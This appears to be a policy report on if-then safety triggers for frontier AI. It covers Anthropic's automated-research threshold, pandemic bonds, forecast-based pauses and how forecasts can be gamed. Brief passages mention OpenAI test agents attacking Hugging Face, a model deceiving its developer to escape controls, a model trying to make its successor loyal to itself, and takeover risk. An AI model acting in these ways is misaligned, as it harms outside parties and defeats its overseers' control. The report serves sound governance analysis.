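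Safeguards can also be hard to lift. If quick tests can't exclude a danger for one model, they are unlikely to exclude it for a more capable successor, so the safeguards stay on for every later model until somebody invents a better test or finds another reason to think the danger is small. This is tolerable for filters on weapons questions, but a pause that could be lifted only under the same condition could last indefinitely.

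Anthropic met the same ambiguity in its threshold for automated AI research. Its policy required a written case about sabotage risk for any model over the threshold. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, the company initially avoided the ambiguity by committing to write such a report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than that one, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. In February 2026 it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but warned that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It published a sabotage report for the model anyway, as it had promised. This approach works because a report takes little effort, and it doesn't carry over to the threshold's more demanding consequences.

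### What version 3 changed

Anthropic's original policy contained stricter written commitments. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the company had committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level. Version 3, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Most of the demanding safeguards are now in the second category, and the company states that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

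The zone of ambiguity was only one of Anthropic's reasons for the rewrite. The company also pointed to a political climate that had turned against regulation, and to the cost of the higher tiers. RAND says its top security level, meant to stop the most capable state attackers, is not currently possible. The rewrite was not simply a failure of evidence triggers, because even a perfectly clear test result would have left Anthropic needing a safeguard it couldn't build alone. But the ambiguity removed the means by which the company had expected to get help from others.

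In place of the old commitment, Anthropic now publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it calls nonbinding, and grades its own progress. It also publishes the periodic risk reports, and must have an outsider review them if they cover a model over the automated-research threshold and leave out important information. For future capability levels, the policy also calls for a strong argument that the risk is contained, instead of the specific controls listed in earlier versions.

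In the policy, Anthropic still promises to delay development, but under different conditions. One is that Anthropic has, or will imminently have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one. It would then delay as needed until it could argue strongly that catastrophic risk was contained, or until it no longer believed it had a significant lead. The other is strong evidence that all the relevant competitors can already make such an argument, in which case Anthropic would delay until it at least matched them. The first condition depends partly on a forecast about rivals' unreleased models. In a close race, Anthropic is unlikely to have clear evidence for that forecast, so the delay would not apply when competition makes cutting corners most tempting. Anthropic says it remains free to pause in other circumstances and would strongly consider doing so.

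The latest published version appears to be 3.4, effective 8 July 2026. It is the fourth revision since February, and two of the four changed the threshold for automated AI research. In April, Anthropic clarified that doubling the rate of progress means doubling the progress of AI capabilities, not the productivity of researchers. In July, it decided that the threshold would not be met if progress held steady or slowed, even if progress would have been dramatically slower still without AI, because that trend would give no reason to expect further acceleration. Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Each change has a plausible rationale, but an interpretation that is still changing as models approach the threshold is another source of delay.

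### A threshold met by expectation

Anthropic's trigger for dramatically accelerated AI research is the best-documented case of an evidence trigger that nearly fired late, or perhaps did. Under version 3.4, research counts as dramatically accelerated if Anthropic can "observe or expect" double the rate of progress that it would have without significant AI contributions. Because AI progress compounds, doubling the rate squares the yearly gain. If computing power and better algorithms together would normally make training nine times as effective in a year, doubling the rate would make it 81 times as effective. Automation must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and further acceleration must seem likely if the trend continues.

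Detecting a doubled rate of progress takes a long time. METR estimated from benchmark scores that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. That estimate rests on about a year of data, during which the company made roughly two years' worth of progress at the earlier rate. Even with that much data, the interval extended well to both sides of the doubling threshold.

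In its August risk report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two, as of 15 July. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed that threshold. Zinner's newsletter article *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) adds that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version of the report. The measurements were too imprecise to distinguish 1.97 from 2, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned toward thinking that the threshold had not yet been crossed in July.

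Meanwhile Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and its filings show its assessment changing over 15 days. On 26 October it warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred. On 2 November it added that this had happened in the past. On 10 November it said it had determined that the threshold was met, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress "rather than on what we have observed from current models". Companies have some reason to lean toward disclosure in a prospectus, because investors can sue over omitted risks. Even so, a critic of voluntary policies would not have predicted that a company would declare it had crossed its own threshold.

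If METR's plausible reading is right and the models crossed the threshold by 15 July, the determination came at least 118 days later. In that time, Model 3 and Model 4 both finished training. If most of the researchers are right, the delay was shorter, and the determination may even have come before the threshold was crossed, since it was about future models. Either way, the word "expect" allowed the trigger to fire on 10 November. Zinner points out that benchmark trends show faster progress only after the research behind it is done. The filing described much of the evidence as "derived from lagging indicators".

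Outsiders can do little to check the determination. According to Zinner, the material Anthropic redacted from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) included forecasts of how future models would score. The filing doesn't specify which future models Anthropic had in mind, how much acceleration it expects, or when it expects it.

It is also unclear what the trigger led to. The November filing committed Anthropic to little more than "evaluating the implications". Twenty days later, Amodei announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models and delayed early training of its next model from November to January. The extra six weeks would let it assign more technical staff to safety and security. He described the training delay as proactive and not a response to a particular safety risk. The determination may have contributed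 to these steps, but the policy didn't compel them, because Version 3.4 doesn't automatically require a halt when the automated-research threshold is met.

### The Hugging Face attack and OpenAI's Critical threshold

A case at OpenAI from the same year looks at first like a clearer example of a late trigger. On 11–13 July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. On 7 August, 25 days after the attack ended, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had reached the top level of its safety framework, Critical, in cybersecurity. It designated Astra as Critical on 1 September, 50 days after the attack ended.

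Those dates alone don't show that the trigger fired late, because that depends on which models the agents ran on. If Astra was among them, it could seriously attack an outside company weeks before OpenAI treated it as possibly Critical, so the trigger was late. If the agents ran only on earlier models that OpenAI had rated below Critical, the trigger for Astra may have been on time. But models below the threshold could then already do serious damage, so OpenAI had either set the threshold too high or based it on ability when the failure was one of containment. Faster testing would help in the first case but not in the second, where OpenAI would need a lower threshold or better isolation for its tests.

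The dates show how the "cannot rule out" rule works at a higher level. OpenAI made its announcement on 7 August, 25 days before it reached a firm conclusion. According to Reuters, the company also paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet its strengthened controls. If OpenAI had waited for the designation, it would have acted 25 days later.

### Waiting for an incident

An incident trigger fires because something has gone wrong, which makes it persuasive without a test or an argument about what a score means. But it can't fire until somebody has been harmed or has narrowly escaped harm. Somebody then has to discover what happened, realise that an AI system was responsible, and tell the people who can act. Each of these steps can take longer than the incident itself.

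Discovery was fairly quick in the Hugging Face case. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, three days after it ended. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its August 2026 incident report. Even so, a rule requiring OpenAI to act on incidents involving its models could not have been triggered until a week after the attack ended.

The Australian Medicare portal case took much longer. The portal, part of the country's public health insurance scheme, was accessed on 18 June 2026, and the Australian government was told on 10 September, 84 days later. It is not clear from these dates how much of that time went on discovering the access and how much on reporting it. A legal deadline can shorten only the time spent on reporting.

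Current laws set fairly tight deadlines of this kind. The European rules are in the code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act. California's are in SB 53, a 2025 law, and New York's are in the RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| Rule | Incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
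| EU code of practice | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| EU code of practice | Death | 10 days |
| EU code of practice | Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| New York RAISE Act | Safety incident | 72 hours |

If someone had discovered the Medicare access on the day it happened and reported it within the longest of these limits, the report would have arrived by 3 July, more than two months earlier. But in Europe the period begins only when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved, and in California only when it discovers the incident. A developer that monitors its systems poorly can therefore take months to find out and still report on time. The reports also go to the regulator in the place that made the rule, so a foreign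 government whose systems were affected may have to wait until somebody passes the news on.

What counts as an incident matters as much as the deadline. Most of the categories in California's law require a death, an injury or a catastrophe that has already begun. The exception covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. That is a near miss, and a useful one to include. But an intrusion that injures nobody and involves no such deception may not qualify. A wider definition would bring earlier warnings along with many trivial ones. And these laws require a report, not a pause, so a regulator would still have to decide what to do. (Whether developers report everything they find is a separate problem, which concerns manipulation more than delay.)

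### The World Bank's pandemic bonds

AI has no long record of incident triggers tied to automatic action, but public health has a useful example. In 2017 the World Bank issued $320 million of pandemic bonds, along with related insurance contracts worth about $105 million. Investors received high interest, more than 11 percent a year on the riskier class, but would lose some or all of their money if an outbreak met stated conditions. That money would go to poor countries to fight the outbreak. The bonds were meant to provide funds before an outbreak got out of hand, without waiting for donors to decide.

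The conditions depended on what had already happened. For Ebola, the bonds would pay only if at least 250 people had died, including at least 20 in a second country, twelve weeks had passed since the outbreak began, and the outbreak was still growing. An independent firm would do the calculation from official figures. An outbreak that doubled every week would be about 4,000 times its original size after twelve weeks.

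An Ebola outbreak that began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in August 2018 killed more than 2,200 people, about nine times the number the bonds required. The bonds paid nothing because nearly all the deaths were in Congo, and the few in neighbouring Uganda fell well short of the required 20. The condition on spread was meant to distinguish an international emergency from a local one, but it excluded the second-largest Ebola outbreak on record, partly because health workers had largely kept the disease from crossing the border.

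The bonds did pay out for Covid-19, but late. The twelve-week wait began at the end of December 2019 and ended in late March, and the growth condition then delayed payment for some weeks more. On 17 April 2020 the calculating firm confirmed that the outbreak met all the conditions, which released about $196 million. By then the official worldwide death count was roughly 150,000, most rich countries were already in lockdown, and governments were committing far larger sums.

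The bonds' defenders reasonably reply that the strict conditions made the bonds saleable. Investors will not buy a bond if they can't estimate how likely they are to lose their money, or if they suspect that an official under pressure could declare a pandemic and take it. Numbers of deaths, countries and weeks can be modelled and are hard to dispute. Looser conditions would have triggered payouts more often, so investors would have demanded higher interest, which donor governments paid. The waiting period also filtered out outbreaks that would have ended without outside money. On this view, the bonds were insurance against the rare worst case, and it was a mistake to expect an early response fund.

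This defence also shows why the delay was hard to remove. Investors, who would lose money when the trigger fired, had to agree to it first, and they accepted it partly because it would seldom fire. AI developers who sign an if-then commitment are in a similar position. The World Bank's facility also had a quicker part, a pool of cash that officials could release on their own judgment. Its conditions could be looser without investors' agreement because the cash was donated. It paid about $60 million towards the response to Ebola in Congo, while the bonds paid nothing.

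## How forecast triggers would work, and how early forecasts have warned

A forecast trigger is meant to avoid the delays of tests and incident reports. The details of how it would work still come from proposals. It is easier to judge how early it would fire, because people have made forecasts about AI for years and some of them can now be checked against what happened.

### Forecasters inside the laboratory

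Abaluck's proposal of June 2026 gives the forecasting job to AI. A government agency, or a contractor working for one, would build several forecasting models on top of frontier models of different origins. These "evaluators" would have read-only access to the code, training runs and research notes of every frontier developer. They could react to a planned training run or a surprising internal result before there was a finished model to test. The trigger would work in four steps:

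1. Each evaluator independently estimates the probability of specified disasters within 1, 3, 6 and 12 months, assuming that the developer goes ahead with its current and planned research.
2. A rule fixed in advance combines the separate risks into one headline probability.
3. If the headline passes a threshold, the developer has to pause frontier development while people carry out an extensive safety audit.
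4. The evaluators keep estimating what the risk would be if work resumed. The pause ends once that estimate has fallen and stayed down for a fixed period.

Step 4 includes the condition "if work resumed" because stopping development lowers the risk by itself. Without that condition, the forecast would drop as soon as the pause began, the pause would end with nothing fixed, and the forecast would rise again.

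The horizons suit different actions. If a safeguard takes six months to build, only the 12-month estimate leaves time for it. A one-month estimate is useful only for an action that takes effect immediately, such as the pause.

For step 2, Abaluck suggests that the headline figure might be the largest of the separate risks. This is simple, but it can understate the total risk when there are several dangers. If the evaluators put the chances of a biological, a cyber and a loss-of-control catastrophe at 4 percent each, and the three are independent, the largest risk is 4 percent but the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.96³, or about 11.5 percent. Only the second figure would cross a 10 percent threshold. The proposal also leaves open how to combine estimates from evaluators that disagree. If four of them estimate 3 percent and a fifth estimates 40 percent, the median is 3 percent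 and the mean is 10.4 percent.

Abaluck thinks a risk of extinction above 10 percent within a year would require immediate action, but adds that even a modest risk could justify a shutdown. He leaves the threshold to later analysis.

Developers will not want a competitor's model to read their code and send information back. The evaluators would therefore run in isolated environments with no outbound network access, and would release only their probabilities and, to the regulator, a sealed record of their reasoning. A company ordered to pause might then see the probability but not the reasoning behind it, which would make the order hard to contest.

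Abaluck doesn't claim that AI can do this job yet. The evaluators would first have to match human forecasters on events frequent enough to score, such as model release dates and the benchmark results of unreleased models. They could also try to predict how much the next model can speed up the training of other models. Given code that trains a small neural network, Claude Mythos Preview made it run about 52 times as fast, compared with 4 times for a skilled human. Until the evaluators match *superforecasters*, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, superforecasters would add less frequent forecasts of their own.

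### A forecast precise enough to score

Abaluck wants every forecast to be as precise as a contract on a betting site. He lists five things each forecast must specify, using a future OpenAI model, GPT-7, as his example.

| What the forecast must specify | Biological example |
|---|---|
| Conditioning event | OpenAI gives general access to GPT-7 through its programming interface before 1 June 2028, without enhanced safeguards such as refusal training, customer screening and tiered access |
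| Outcome and severity | A biological incident assisted by AI kills at least 1 million people |
| Time limit | By 1 June 2029 |
| Place and population | Human deaths anywhere in the world |
| Causal role of the model | The incident would not have happened without access to GPT-7, or that access contributed substantially |

This forecast only covers what happens if OpenAI releases GPT-7 without the safeguards. A regulator would need a second forecast, with the safeguards, to know how much they help. Abaluck agrees that such comparisons are in principle more relevant to decisions, but expects them to depend heavily on the details of each measure. If OpenAI adds the safeguards, the first forecast's condition is never met and nobody can score it.

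The model's causal role is the hardest part to judge. After an epidemic, investigators would have to find the attackers, reconstruct what they asked the model, and decide whether they could have carried out the attack with a textbook or a competitor's model instead. The severity threshold is easier to apply, but it would exclude an attack that killed 300,000 people. The dashboard would need several such forecasts for each kind of disaster.

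### A monthly ceiling on risk

The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, published *How to pace the US frontier* in August 2026. It proposes that the US government appoint several outside assessors and give them an employee's level of access to each frontier company. Each assessor would estimate the risk from each company's operations over a specified future period. A weighted average of the estimates, with the same weights for every company, would have to stay below a ceiling, for example a 1 percent existential risk per company per month.

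That figure rests on four assumptions, which the group offers as an illustration:

- At full speed, 18 months pass between AI that fully automates coding and AI that dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.
- Going at full speed carries a 75 percent chance of an irreversible AI takeover.
- Regulation could reduce that to about 40 percent while keeping the United States ahead of China.
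- Three frontier companies share the risk.

To convert these to a monthly rate, it helps to use a *hazard*, the chance per month that the catastrophe happens, given that it hasn't happened yet. The economist Gan (2026) explains in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that hazards add up over time, and a total hazard H gives a probability of 1 − e^(−H). Conversely, a probability P corresponds to a total hazard of −ln(1 − P).

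| | Chance of takeover | Total hazard | Per month, over 18 months | Per company per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 75% | 1.39 | 7.7% | 2.6% |
| With regulation | 40% | 0.51 | 2.8% | 0.95% |

The last figure matches the group's "roughly 1%". (The group expects less risk early in the period and more later, so it would set the maximum for any single month somewhat higher than the average.)

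This calculation assumes the period stays at 18 months, although the ceiling is supposed to slow companies down. If the same progress took 30 months and all three companies used their full 1 percent each month, the total hazard would be 0.9 and the chance of takeover 59 percent. Keeping that chance to 40 percent would require a ceiling of about 0.57 percent a month. A monthly ceiling therefore needs a limit on cumulative risk as well, because a company could stay under the ceiling and still accumulate a dangerous amount of risk over time.

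The group calls its threshold "enormously high" and contrasts it with the limit American regulators set for aircraft, one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours. A risk of one percent a month amounts to 11.4 percent a year for one company and about 30 percent for three. That is roughly three times the yearly risk Abaluck gave as an example of a clearly unacceptable one, although his figure was for extinction and this one is for takeover. The group sets the threshold this high because it starts from what the United States could achieve alone while China carries on, and it thinks going at full speed would be much worse.

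The same proposal includes cruder options, such as a temporary pause. Another option sets minimum shares of computing power, for example 70 percent for serving outside customers and 25 percent for published safety research. A third allows only models trained at least nine months earlier to help with AI research. Auditors can check compliance with any of these without estimating risk. The group also proposes that the government measure capabilities, perhaps with an index that combines many benchmarks, and adjust the compute shares accordingly.

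Even so, the group considers a well-run risk ceiling the best option. Fixed compute shares gain most of their extra time while capabilities are still fairly low, but extra time is more useful later, when the danger is greater and AI can help more with safety research. A ceiling also rewards precautions other than slowing down. For example, if a company catches a model trying to make its successor loyal to itself, the company should withdraw that model, and a ceiling gives it a reason to do so, while a compute share doesn't. Gan observes that a ceiling fixes the risk and lets the dates of progress vary, while compute rules do the reverse.

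The group's doubts are mostly about the assessors. It expects AI companies to press assessors to accept their models as safe, and thinks it is difficult to build an institution that withstands such pressure. A badly run ceiling could then displace rules that are harder to game. A government could also use a harsh assessment to punish a company it disliked, and nobody could prove that the assessor's judgment was biased, whereas a compute rule applies to every company equally. Competent assessors who will commit to a number are also scarce. The group cites a METR risk report as a precedent, but that report contains no quantitative risk estimates.

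Gan shows how much such an assessor would have to know. In a scenario based largely on the AI Futures Project's numbers, the final model's hazard without further safety research would be about 57 times the ceiling, so research would have to halve it nearly six times. With every chip used for safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months and the full reduction about 17. China would need about a year to catch up if the American frontier halted, so development can take at most 18 + 12 = 30 months. Development can meet both the ceiling and the deadline only if safety research is at least 57 percent as productive as the scenario assumes. Nobody has measured its productivity in these terms, so the 57 percent figure is mainly useful for showing that the promise depends on it.

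The ceiling also needs a trigger. The group is confident that aggressive limits would be good from roughly the point when AI fully automates coding, which its members' median forecasts put between 2027 and 2030. It concedes that by the time people agree AI has reached that point, AI may already have passed more dangerous milestones.

### Forecasts with no pause attached

Existing rules use forecasts more modestly. Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a developer divides the main risks into tiers. For each risk, it must estimate when it reasonably expects to have a model above the highest tier its existing models have reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and can draw on surveys, pooled forecasts and estimates made with other developers. The developer must also justify the estimate, including its assumptions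 and uncertainties.

Under the code, a developer must describe the safeguards it would need once a model reaches each tier, so the trigger is still evidence that a model has reached the tier. If the developer forecasts an 80 percent chance of reaching the next tier within three months, the forecast alone doesn't require it to add safeguards. The code comes closest to a forecast trigger in its rules on updating safety frameworks, where a forecast can trigger a review. For instance, a developer must reassess its framework early if it can foresee that a change in how it develops models will make a risk unacceptable.

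The developer makes the estimate itself, but it must give the European AI Office an unredacted copy of the framework within five business days of its confirmation, and again after each update. After a few years, the office could compare each company's estimates with what happened. That record would be useful if the office ever wanted to attach consequences to the estimates.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written for an imaginary developer that mostly follows the code, suggests how a forecast could matter anyway. The draft requires the company to have security against most thieves before it develops a model that can complete realistic eight-hour machine-learning projects half the time. To meet that deadline, the company must predict which training run will produce such a model.

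Prediction markets could supply forecasts from outside the company. A contract typically pays a dollar if an event happens, so a price of 30 cents implies a probability of roughly 30 percent. In *We need well-capitalized prediction markets for AI impacts* (Empiricrafting, 2026), the economists Fradkin, Jabarian and Koh proposed that AI companies, large technology firms and philanthropic donors pay to set up markets on AI's capabilities and its effects on jobs. Few good markets like these exist because a market with few traders has noisy prices, which keep other traders away. Long contracts also tie up money that could be earning interest. Sponsors would pay traders to post offers to buy and sell, but the traders would still bet their own money. The economists don't know how much sponsorship this would take.

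They set four criteria for a good contract:

- *Verifiability.* Anyone can check the outcome objectively.
- *Stability.* Somebody will keep publishing the underlying figure, measured in the same way.
- *Robustness to gaming.* The quantity is too large for a trader to move.
- *Attention.* Enough people care about the question to trade on it.

Many AI safety triggers would do badly on these. As a contract that fails on verifiability, the economists give the question of whether AI will have caused sales of a breakfast cereal to double, because nobody can observe what caused them. Abaluck's biological forecast has the same weakness in its causal part. A contract on whether a company reports crossing its own danger threshold fails on stability, since the economists rule out anything that depends on one company's voluntary disclosure. Anthropic's two revisions of its automated-research threshold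 in 2026 show why. Official figures on employment in a large occupation meet the first three criteria easily, but they give no warning of a biological weapon. (A contract on human extinction has a further problem, which is that no winner could collect.)

### Late on tests, early in the laboratory

All of these proposals assume that forecasts come before the events they describe. The clearest counterexample is in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top general forecasters about the risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert put the risk at 0.3 percent, or 1.5 percent if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. That test has 322 multiple-choice questions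 about practical laboratory problems, written with 57 virologists, according to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*.

The median respondent expected AI to reach that level after 2030. When the institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, compared models with teams of virologists, they found that OpenAI's o3 had matched the top performers by April 2025. The forecast was more than five years too late. A trigger requiring a 50% chance of the event within two years would not have fired before it happened.

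In an earlier tournament, forecasters also underestimated how well models would do by June 2025 on benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that domain experts assigned probabilities of 21.4, 25 and 43.5 percent to the results models achieved, and that superforecasters underestimated progress even more.

Forecasts about practical laboratory skill erred in the opposite direction. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists about a trial still under way. The trial gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. One group had only the internet, and the other also had language models from mid-2025, some with their biological safeguards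 removed.

| Share of novices completing all three tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast, all respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

About five people in one group and four in the other succeeded, so the trial can't exclude a modest benefit from AI, but it does show that the forecasts were far too high. The evidence trigger in the first section required safeguards if more than 10 percent of novices using a model completed a task of this kind. At that threshold, the median forecast would have set off a trigger, as would the superforecasters' forecast alone, but the trial result would not have. A trigger based on either forecast would therefore have produced a false alarm, which would have been expensive if it had held back a model.

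After seeing the results, the forecasters expected 7 percent of the AI group to succeed if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11 percent in 2030. One study had moved the date when they expected the success rate to pass 10 percent from 2025 to about 2030.

The forecasters expected AI to pass the written test much later than it did, but they also expected it to be more useful in the laboratory than it was. The trial used models from the summer of 2025, a few months after o3 had matched the virologists on the written test, and found that they gave novices no measurable help in the laboratory. A virology trigger that missed the April 2025 crossing may therefore have missed little real danger, at least from novices at that date. This is somewhat reassuring about the outcome but not about the forecasts, because it depends on one error offsetting the other.

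The virology study also shows how difficult it is to act on a conditional forecast. By the experts' estimates, the risk for 2028 should have risen fivefold once AI passed the test. When Parry and colleagues later asked a different group about a slightly broader version of the same risk, the median was again 0.3 percent. The results don't contradict each other, since the respondents were different, but a regulator who had relied on the first survey would have expected a higher number.

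### A back-test on task horizons

The Forecasting Research Institute's regular panel on AI allows a more exact test of lead time. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), panellists predicted the longest software task, on METR's measure, that any model would complete with 80 percent success by the end of 2026. The 80 percent threshold is stricter than the 50 percent one used earlier, so the task lengths are shorter. The survey ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, and the record when it opened was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. The panel includes 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both this survey and the first one in 2025.

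On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. Within 18 days of the survey's opening, the record had risen by 84 percent of the increase the median expert expected by the end of December.

Suppose a rule had required safeguards once the median expert gave at least even odds that some model would pass 3 hours by the end of 2026. A median forecast of 3.4 hours implies slightly better than even odds of passing 3, so the rule would have required safeguards. But the judge could not have known the panel's median until the survey closed on 11 May, three days after METR reported the event the rule was supposed to anticipate.

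If the judge had polled everyone on the opening day and received the same answers, the trigger would have fired 18 days early. METR needs at least one to two weeks for an evaluation, so the model must have existed for much of that time, and the trigger would have given very little warning before the model existed. With a threshold of 4 hours, the trigger would not have fired at all. The result also slightly overstates the forecasters' skill, because anyone who answered in the last few days could have seen METR's figure first.

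The panellists were right about the direction, but the rule still failed because surveys, like periodic tests, leave gaps between them when the event can happen. Continuous forecasts from a market or from Abaluck's evaluators would remove those gaps, but they wouldn't correct an underestimate of how fast AI is progressing.

Whether a trigger fires can also depend on which panel makes the forecast. The median expert gave even odds that AI would reach an 80 percent time horizon of 8 hours by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028, and the median member of the public by 2037. A trigger requiring even odds by the end of 2028 would have fired only if it used the superforecasters' median.

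### Forecasts that move both ways

Forecasts of more general abilities have no outcome to check yet, but their movements show how stable a trigger based on them would be. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, found that estimates from surveys, markets and models have mostly moved earlier. In a large survey of AI researchers, the median year in which machines outperform humans at every task moved forward 13 years, to 2047, compared with a survey a year before. Rewording the question without changing the definition can move such answers by 10 to 15 years. (Language models drafted most of the text of this RAND publication, and its researchers directed and checked the work.)

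Other median forecasts have moved later. Sarma and colleagues report that in 2025, estimates using the criteria of Metaculus, a public forecasting site, placed general AI about five years away, or roughly 2030. By 26 July 2026, Metaculus's median forecast for the first general AI system was October 2032. A trigger that required even odds of such a system by the end of 2030 would have been close to firing in 2025 and clearly short of firing a year later.

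FutureSearch describes a similar reversal by Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, forecasters at the AI Futures Project, who moved their dates later during 2025 and then earlier in early 2026, after rapid progress at Anthropic. A pause that depended on their median could have begun, ended and begun again, even if every forecast was made carefully. A rule can require the estimate to stay past the threshold for several months, as Abaluck's does before a pause ends, but requiring this before a pause begins would reduce the lead time.

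Forecasts often change because the evidence has changed. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, one forecaster raised his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15 percent to slightly under 30 percent, as he revised his view of how well models handle large software projects. A 25 percent trigger would have fired on his estimate, but only after the models had shown what they could do. Some forecasts are calculated from test results. The original AI Futures model used METR's time horizons to predict when AI would fully automate coding, according to AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026). If the tests are late or no longer measure the best models, forecasts based on them are affected too.

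### Everyday questions and rare catastrophes

Abaluck's case for AI forecasters rests partly on ForecastBench, a benchmark on which models and people predict real events before anyone knows the outcome. Forecasts are graded by *Brier score*, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives 80 percent scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Always answering 50 percent earns a score of 0.25.

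According to Abaluck's analysis, the best models of 2025–26 are clearly better than those of 2024 and about as accurate as the median member of the public, but still worse than superforecasters. People answered the benchmark's questions only in July 2024, so he compared the newer models with them indirectly, using two older models. GPT-4.1 scored about 0.015 better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the six rounds where both appeared, and he used this difference to put the two periods on one scale. He chose the best model for each round from its earlier results, because picking the winner afterwards would reward luck.

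Forecasters disagree about how far the models trail superforecasters. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* called it unfair to compare a single model with the median of many superforecasters, because pooling usually improves a forecast. The same post quotes the economist Tyler Cowen's guess that AI will match the top human forecasters in one to two years, and the forecaster Nate Silver's guess that it will take 10 to 15. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) objects that the institute's summary made superforecasters sound more confident about AI's progress than its full report did. Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' predictions, though it recommends combining those predictions with AI. Abaluck's evaluators would have inside information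 that no benchmark model has, which might close the gap with superforecasters, but nobody has tested this.

Even a model that beat the superforecasters on ForecastBench might be poor at estimating catastrophes, because errors in small probabilities barely change the score. Suppose the true chance of a disaster is 1 percent and a forecaster says 0.1 percent, a tenfold underestimate. The expected penalty for this error is the square of the gap, (0.01 − 0.001)², or about 0.00008. The difference between the scores of GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more than 180 times as large. A model could improve its average score considerably by getting better at forecasting elections and share prices, yet still be wrong by a factor of ten about epidemics.

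Waiting for outcomes doesn't help much with scoring forecasts either. If the risk is 1 percent a year, there is a 37 percent chance that a century passes without the event. A successful pause makes scoring even harder, because it prevents the forecast event. Sarma and colleagues list the shortage of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. They advise planners to use forecasts to prepare for a range of scenarios, and to tie triggers to observable indicators, such as AI that completes several-week software projects on its own.

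Abaluck proposes validating the evaluators on intermediate events, such as smaller biosecurity failures. This is sensible and would expose a forecaster who is bad at everything, but it is less clear whether it would identify one who is good at forecasting catastrophes. Parry and colleagues ranked their 77 respondents by accuracy on the laboratory trial and compared their estimates of the probability of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028. The median was 0.18 percent among the most accurate 15 and 0.3 percent overall, a small difference compared with the disagreement within the group. The middle half of all respondents' estimates ranged from 0.005 percent to 1 percent, a factor of 200, so whether a trigger set at 0.5 percent fired could depend on whom the regulator had asked.

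## How an interested party can move a forecast trigger

Honest experts disagree so widely about the probability of the same catastrophe that a dishonest estimate is easy to hide among theirs. The usual safeguard is paying forecasters for accuracy, but they lose very little money by lying unless the lie is large. Someone who wants to keep a trigger from firing often needs to shift a forecast by only two or three percentage points.

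### One forecaster with a stake

Take a regulator who relies on one forecaster and pays her by the Brier score, converted into money:

> payment = s × (1 − (outcome − report)²)

Here s is the most she can earn. If she believes the probability is p and reports r, she expects a squared error of p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r². This rearranges to p(1 − p) + (p − r)². The p(1 − p) part reflects the uncertainty of the event, and nothing she reports will change it. The rest is zero if she reports what she believes. So a false report costs her, on average,

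> s × (p − r)²

Economists call a payment rule *proper* if honesty earns the most on average, as it does here. But that assumes she cares only about the payment. Suppose she also gains B if the trigger stays silent, perhaps because she owns shares in the developer. The cheapest lie that silences a trigger with threshold t is a report just below t, which costs her s(p − t)². She comes out ahead whenever her belief is above the threshold by less than

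> √(B/s)

If s is $10,000, the threshold is 10 percent and she believes the probability is 12 percent, reporting just under 10 percent costs her about $4. Anyone who would gain more than $4 if the trigger does not fire has a reason to do this.

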